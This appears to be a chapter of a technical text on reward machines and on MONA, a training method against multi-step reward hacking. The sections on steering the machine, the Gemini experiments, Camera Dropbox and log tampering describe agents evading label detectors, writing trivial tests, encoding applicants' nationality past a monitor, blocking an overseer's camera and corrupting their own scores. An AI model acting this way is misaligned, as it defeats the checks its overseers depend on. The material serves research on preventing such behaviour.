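Writing a reward machine by hand takes work, so several researchers have tried to learn one from data. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) introduced Prob-IRM, which starts training with a provisional machine and learns a new one whenever a run appears to contradict the current one. A solver searches for the machine that minimizes the length of its description plus penalties for the runs it fails to explain. Agents that used the learned machines performed about as well as agents with handmade ones,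 and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to summarize the past.

Prob-IRM allows for unreliable detectors, but somebody still has to supply the events. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a neural network to learn the labels and the reward machine together from raw observations and rewards, though their experiments assumed that the number of events was known. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses no separate labeling function.

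These methods learn from runs that already have the right rewards or outcomes. If nobody penalizes the office agent for a leak, they cannot learn the rule from the data. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) instead infers a reward machine from the states that an agent passes through and the policy it follows, without using any rewards or events. The demonstrations then have to show the behavior that the designer wants.

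Rewards can also vary by chance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) describe an agent that finds equipment, mines gold or platinum, and takes the metal to a market where prices fluctuate. An ordinary learning method would either fail to find a machine that fits the data or build a huge one that treated every change in price as a new rule. Their machine outputs a probability distribution instead of a number. They proved that two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their average rewards always match, so the learner can work without the exact distributions as long as it knows a limit on the noise.

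### What a finite machine cannot count

A reward machine with k + 1 states can count up to k Sends, but no finite machine can count without limit. For example, if there is no limit on how many times the office agent can grant access, no finite machine can check that it has Revoked access exactly as many times as it has granted it before rewarding it for Finishing.

Suppose a machine has m states. A run can begin with any number of grants from 0 to m, which gives m + 1 possibilities, so at least two different numbers of grants, i and j, must leave the machine in the same state. If the agent then Revokes i times and Finishes after those grants in both runs, the machine must give both the same reward, although only the run with i grants should be rewarded. The office can avoid the problem by limiting the number of outstanding grants or by having the environment keep the count.

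*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines. A stack is a list in which the machine can add or remove items only at the top. To balance grants and Revokes, the machine adds an item for each grant and removes one for each Revoke. A stack can also record order. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same route. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way out, the top item is always the next move to reverse.

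An agent that sees the whole stack has far more situations to learn about than one that sees only the top item. With four directions, routes of up to ten steps can produce 1,398,101 different stacks. The top item has only five possible values, including an empty stack, and it is enough to choose the next move in this task. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether seeing only the top few items reduces the reward the agent can earn.

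An earlier extension used counters instead of a stack. Two or more counters can express any condition a computer program can check, but the number of situations can grow very quickly as the counts rise.

### Machines built from language and images

In *RM-VLM* (2026), Parac and Ardon describe a system that builds a machine from a task description in ordinary language, such as "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box." A language model chooses the events and writes the machine. A second model then labels the events in pictures of the environment. The experiments used Gemma-4-31B for both steps.

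The generated machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts and malformed in the other six. But the agents in the training experiments used the experts' machines, so errors in generated machines did not affect those results, which measure how well the system labels images and rewards progress.

In one task, an agent on a small grid had to visit six objects in an order that depended on their colors. It succeeded in 98% of test runs, while agents trained on a model's judgment of the whole task almost never succeeded. In a 3D environment, the agent had to collect three balls in order without ever picking up a box. It succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the best alternative.

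A further test shows why the alternatives did poorly. The image model had to estimate an agent's progress toward a triangle and then a circle from pictures shown in random order. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.54 with the true order. When the environment turned each visited object yellow, the correlation rose to 0.88, because each picture now recorded part of the history. Splitting the run at the point where the agent reached the triangle, and judging the two parts separately, raised the correlation to 0.99.

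### When a label is wrong

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) warns that one mistake can carry forward into all later predictions, because each new machine state depends on the previous one. If the office's labeling function misses a Read, the machine stays in "no Read yet" and gives the agent +1 for every leak. This trains the agent to leak more, whereas a monitor with the same fault would only fail to stop the leaks.

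One remedy is to keep a probability for each machine state. Suppose the agent Reads at 10% of steps, and the detector misses 10% of Reads but never reports one that didn't happen. After one step without a reported Read, the probability that no Read occurred is 0.90/0.91. After nine such steps, it is (0.90/0.91)⁹, or about 90.5%, so the average reward for a Send is slightly below zero.

Parac and Ardon tested a more elaborate version, which also uses knowledge about which events can occur together and which must come before others. They randomly reversed 2% of the labels in two grid tasks. Agents whose machines treated every label as correct succeeded 55% and 70% of the time, while those whose machines used probabilities succeeded 79% and 85%. In another task, a robot had to close and lock a drawer and a window using the image model's labels. It succeeded in 16% of runs when its machine treated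 every label as correct and in 53% when its machine used probabilities, still far below the 97% it achieved when the labels were all correct.

### Events that nobody listed

Even a perfect labeling function reports only the events its designer chose. If the office lists emails as Sends but leaves out web forms, the agent can paste the confidential text into a form without penalty. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that designers may fail to penalize harmful side effects and that agents may find unintended ways to earn reward. Reward machines make it easier to write a rule about history, but they don't solve this problem.

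A designer can also build a reward machine that requires more than the task does. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, point out that a machine may require event a before event b when the reverse order would be quicker. The agent then learns the best policy for the machine, which may not be the best for the task. They instead build machines from all the plans a planner can find for a goal. For example, an agent can build a bridge from wood and either iron or grass, collecting the materials in any order. Such a machine gives the agent more freedom, but the planner still needs a description of the environment that includes everything relevant.

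### Earning reward by steering the machine

An agent trained on its total reward has an incentive to reach some machine states rather than others, because the state affects what it can earn later. Designers often want this. If the office agent has five messages to Send and a file to Read, it earns a reward of 5 by Sending all the messages before Reading the file.

Suppose the agent needs a fact from the file before it can write the messages. If it opens the file in the usual way, the machine moves to "Read done", and each message would reduce the reward by 10. But if it copies the text with a script that the labeling function doesn't recognize as a Read, the machine stays in "no Read yet" and the agent earns 5 for the five messages. This total is the same as in the harmless run, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer either run.

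Running the script earns no reward itself, but Q-learning raises the value of running it through the term for the next state, which includes the reward for the messages that follow. An agent trained only on the immediate reward for each action would not learn to run the script to get that later reward, though it could still learn to Send after the script had run.

An agent could also increase its reward by causing false labels. Suppose the office adds a Clear event, which moves the machine back to "no Read yet" when a person confirms that the agent has erased its notes. If the labeling function detects Clear by searching tool names for certain words, as the faulty approval check did with "ack" and Slack, the agent can trigger a false Clear by calling any tool whose name contains one of them. Every later Send would then increase its reward again.

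The way the rewards add up creates this incentive, though an agent might never discover the trick during training. If it does, keeping probabilities for the machine's states may not help. Parac and Ardon use runs they collected before training to estimate how often each label is wrong. An agent that learns to cause a particular error will make that error more common than they estimated, so the probabilities for the machine's states will also be wrong.

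## What approval-based training must carry across steps

An agent trained on its total reward can gain reward by taking an early action that corrupts the record used to score its later ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes this incentive by changing how training credits actions. Myopic optimization credits each action only with its immediate reward. Non-myopic approval is an overseer's score for an action that includes how useful the action is predicted to be later.

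Approval-based training aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a strategy that its designers don't want and that takes at least two steps to work.

### Crediting each action with its own score

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose actions that maximize the expected value of

r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …

With MONA, it learns to choose the action at each step that maximizes

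r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's judgment of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing how the run turns out.

To train a neural network this way, a program collects whole runs as usual, splits them into single-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and applies a standard learning algorithm. What happens at step five then cannot change the credit for step four.

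The agent can still learn to act for the long term. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval score A equals the future reward that the best policy would earn after the action. If A instead equals the future reward that an expert's policy would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent may also have to think about the future to work out which actions the overseer will score highly.

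### What the theorem rules out

Farquhar and colleagues analyze the agent's incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. It has this incentive exactly when the diagram contains a path of arrows from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the action.

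Each action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on. Each state also affects a reward. Ordinary training counts all later rewards toward an action, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. MONA counts only the current step's reward and approval. According to the theorem, the agent then has a control incentive over that reward, that approval and the state its action directly produces, but not over any later state or reward.

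The agent can therefore still gain by fooling the overseer about the current action, for example with a persuasive but false explanation. The theorem also describes what training rewards, not everything a trained agent might do. An agent could take the first step of a hack because that step scores well by itself, or because it acquired a harmful goal earlier in training.

### Two experiments with language models

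Farquhar and colleagues first compared the two kinds of training on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Both kinds used the same rewards and differed only in which actions received credit for them.

In one task, the agent, Gemini, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The main reward for the code was the share of those tests that it passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

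After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. It earned high rewards but did badly on tests that the researchers kept back. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but did better on those tests. The researchers trained each kind of agent ten times.

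In the other task, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

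The ordinarily trained agents earned rewards above 0.4, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. They conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, these agents' rewards fell sharply, but the MONA agents' rewards, which averaged about 0.4, did not. As with the scheduling assistant, comparing runs revealed a dependence on nationality that a monitor reading one run at a time had missed.

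The agents may not have learned to hide nationality from the penalty. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained agent still conveyed it through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01.

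Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that pushes in only one box. An agent trained with this exact approval did not learn to block the camera when credit covered one step, but it did when credit covered enough steps.

Adding random noise to the approval made the myopic agent less reliable at the task. At moderate noise levels, giving credit over a few steps restored good performance without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent needed credit over more steps before it could do the task. In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always hacked, and training it with MONA stopped the hacking, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

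The exact approval contained a lot of help, because it came from a policy that already did what the designers wanted. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing it with a learned approver. This approver used two classifiers, one to predict intended behavior and one to predict hacking, and scored each action by the difference between their predictions:

| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
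|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues released the results in the first two rows, and Heath checked them without retraining the agents. The learned approver's result comes from a training run of 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath tried training lengths from 768 to 3,072 steps, mostly with one run per setting.

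Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result therefore doesn't show that a learned approver would prevent hacking by an agent skilled enough to try it. One of the classifiers had also learned from examples of hacking, so the test provides little evidence about hacks that nobody has labeled.

### An approver that cannot recognize the leak

MONA removes the reward for setting up a later hack, but it does not ensure that the approver can recognize a harmful sequence. An approver with no memory of earlier steps cannot recognize one, even under MONA.

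To see the difference, suppose the office agent has two steps and can Read once and Send once. A Read is worth 2, a Send 1, and Other work 0. The agent must never Send after a Read. Training is myopic throughout, so the agent learns to choose the highest-scoring action at each step.

A memoryless approver gives Read a score of 2 and Send a score of 1, regardless of earlier actions. The agent learns to Read first, since 2 is more than 1, and then to Send, since 1 is more than 0. It learns to leak the file without planning, because each action scored best when the agent took it.

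An approver that remembers the Read gives −10 to any Send that follows it. The agent still learns to Read first, because a Read scores 2 and a Send scores 1. It then does Other work, which scores 0, instead of sending. It never leaks the file, but it never sends the message either.

**An approver that also forecasts** adds the most that the agent could still earn without breaking the rule:

| First action | Its own value | Best allowed value afterwards | Score |
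|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Send | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agent now learns to Send first and Read second, which completes both jobs safely. The approver still allows a first Read but gives it no credit for later work, because that Read rules out sending the message.

Ordinary training with the second approver would also teach Send then Read, because that order earns 3 in total, while stopping after the Read earns 2. The learning algorithm would find the better order itself, whereas under MONA the approver has to predict it.

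### What the approver needs for each kind of harm

The approval state is the history state, remaining budget and other carried information on which an approver's score depends. Its contents depend on the harm:

| Harm | Example | What the approver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order or forbidden combination | Sending after a Read | A history state, here one flag |
| Too much in total | Paying suppliers more than 2,500 in a week | The remaining budget |
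| Point of no return | Deleting one of two copies of a record | A forecast of whether a safe continuation exists |
| Omission | Leaving a contractor's access open | The duties still owed, and whether the agent can still meet them |
| Harmful plan that no rule names | Taking the customer list | Probabilities for the agent's possible goals |
| Leak that shows only between runs | Choosing a meeting slot because of a secret interview | A comparison run with the secret changed |

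The approver may need to track upcoming expenses as well as the remaining budget. Suppose two payments of 900 would leave the payments agent with 700, and an essential bill for 900 is due on Friday. An approver that tracks only the remaining budget may teach the agent to make both payments, even if the second is less important than the bill. An approver that also knows about the bill can give the second payment a low score.

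Training has an advantage over blocking when the harm is an omission. An approver can score Revoke above every other action once the contractor has finished, which teaches the agent to propose it. This makes the revocation more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Beliefs about an agent's goals are harder to use in training. If an action scores badly because it looks like part of a theft, the agent may learn to choose a less suspicious action that serves the same theft. Under MONA, an action earns no credit for making later steps look less suspicious, but the agent can still score better by making the current action look innocent.

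For the scheduling leak, the approver can ask what the agent would propose if the private reason were different, and lower the score if the proposals differ. The approver can do this before anyone receives an offer, so the score doesn't have to depend on how people respond.

### Does remembering the past restore the incentive?

Once an approver remembers the past, early actions affect later scores. The theorem implies that this need not bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

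An action a receives the score q(H, a), where H is the approval state before the action. After the action, the approver updates H to H′, which affects the next score, q(H′, a′). The action a can therefore affect the next score through H′, but myopic training doesn't count that score toward a, so this path creates no incentive to control H′. This follows without a new theorem because the states in Farquhar and colleagues' diagram can include the approver's record.

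Suppose the agent in the two-step example can also copy the file with a script that is wrongly recorded as Other work. The approver then gives 4 instead of 1 to a message based on the copied text.

Under ordinary training, running the script and then Sending earns 0 + 4 = 4, more than the 3 for Send then Read, so the agent learns to evade the record. Under MONA, the forecasting approver gives the script 2, the same as Other work, and gives a Send 3, so the agent learns to Send first. The approver that only remembers gives the script 0, which is less than it gives a Read.

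The approver reads its record in every case. What matters is whether the script receives any of the credit for the message.

### Scores that depend on outcomes

Later results can also affect an earlier action's score through the approver. Suppose the approver waits until the office run ends, likes the message, and then gives high scores to every action that led to it. The script would receive credit for the message, even though the learning algorithm is myopic.

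Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. They had a fixed model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later decisions. But it learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed model reached the rewarded decision, and nationality again affected the results.

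They rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and scores the action by how much it would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result.
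5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates credit as ordinary training would.

The last method is ordinary reinforcement learning with a different name. A prediction market is also risky, because traders could notice that a slanted summary will earn a high reward and bid up its score without pointing out the problem. The forecast in the office example is safer because it counts only continuations that the approver understands and allows.

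### Credit over several steps

A designer can give an action credit for the next few steps' rewards and use approval only for what comes later. This helps if the approver's forecasts are poor, but it also rewards any hack short enough to fit within those steps. In the office example, two steps of credit are enough to give the script its 4.

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues made the hack harder by requiring more boxes to block the camera. Agents could then receive credit over more steps before they learned to hack. A designer who doesn't know the shortest hack can't calculate a safe number of steps this way, so the researchers recommend a conservative estimate.

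The size of a step matters for the same reason. If the agent can submit one script that Reads the file and Sends the text, the whole leak is a single action and myopic training offers no protection against it, so the approver has to examine what the script does. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### One set of weights at every step

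A language-model agent normally uses the same weights at every step, so training on a late step can change how it behaves at an early one. The theorem covers the incentive for each action and doesn't rule out such side effects.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners that should ignore future rewards actually ignore them. Their agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by 0.5 and increased its next reward by 1. A myopic agent should therefore always defect.

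A simple policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, passed this test. Q-learning with no credit for future rewards failed in three of five runs, where the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent couldn't see its previous choice but tended to repeat it, so it was often cooperating again when it received the reward for having cooperated before. This made cooperation look better than it was.

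This failure occurs only when the previous choice is hidden from the agent. If the agent keeps separate estimates for each previous choice, defecting earns 0.5 more in both cases, so the misleading correlation disappears. An agent trained by Q-learning should therefore see any part of the approval state that affects its scores, because hiding it does not reliably keep training myopic.

Krueger and colleagues found a second route when they trained several agents at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate earned more, so selection spread cooperation even though each agent's own training was myopic. If developers trained several office agents with MONA and kept the one with the highest total score, they could likewise select an agent that evaded the record.

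One remedy was to move the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so that one agent's cooperation benefited the next agent to arrive. This brought cooperation close to its level without selection in most settings, but in one setting the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy didn't work in a separate simulation of news recommendations.

### Logs that the agent can change

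In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents that could alter their own scores. The agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world, where the distance between two blocks represented the score. An agent could move one block to change only its next score, or the other to change every later score.

| Training | Episodes with tampering |
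|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% |
| Myopic approval, two algorithms | 18% and 26% |
| Decoupled approval, the same two algorithms | 6% and 12% |
| Training on scores the agent could not change | 6% |

The last row gives a rough rate for accidental disturbances. Agents trained on myopic approval tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, but they didn't go out of their way to reach the blocks. This fits the theorem, under which agents have an incentive to corrupt the current step's score but none to prepare for future corruption.

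Decoupled approval weakens the remaining incentive. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent performs one, and the approver scores the other. If the performed action raises every score by the same amount, no action gains an advantage on average. Uesato and colleagues proved that the expected policy-gradient update is then the same as without tampering.

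They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. Suppose the office agent changes the log to indicate that the user has authorized outside messages. This raises the scores of Sends in particular, so the corruption no longer cancels out.

An approver can also score an action before the agent performs it. The action then can't corrupt its own score, provided the approver updates the log only afterwards. Uesato and colleagues considered this impractical with a human approver, because the agent would have to wait for a score at every step.

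Neither method corrects a log that is already false, so the approver still needs a record that the agent can't alter, even when the agent has no incentive to.

### What this kind of training costs

MONA can prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves initially looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably have given the move a low score, but ordinary training could reward it because winning at Go is well defined.

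Office work has less dramatic versions of this problem. Ordinary training can wait for a client's reply before rewarding the email that prompted it, but an approver under MONA must judge the email before the reply arrives. If the approver predicts the reply wrongly, the agent learns the wrong behavior.

The forecasts also take work. Uesato and colleagues trained most of their agents for about 100 million steps and used a neural network in place of a human approver. They cite earlier methods that learned Atari bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but judging an office agent's plans is harder. Decoupled approval makes this harder still because the approver must imagine the results of actions the agent never takes.

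Smaller steps are easier to inspect, but the approver has to score more of them and account for more of the future in each score. A detailed approval state adds more work because the approver may have to consider the remaining budget, unfinished duties and possible goals together.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA. They expected that developers could detect and correct most reward hacking for a while, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them all.
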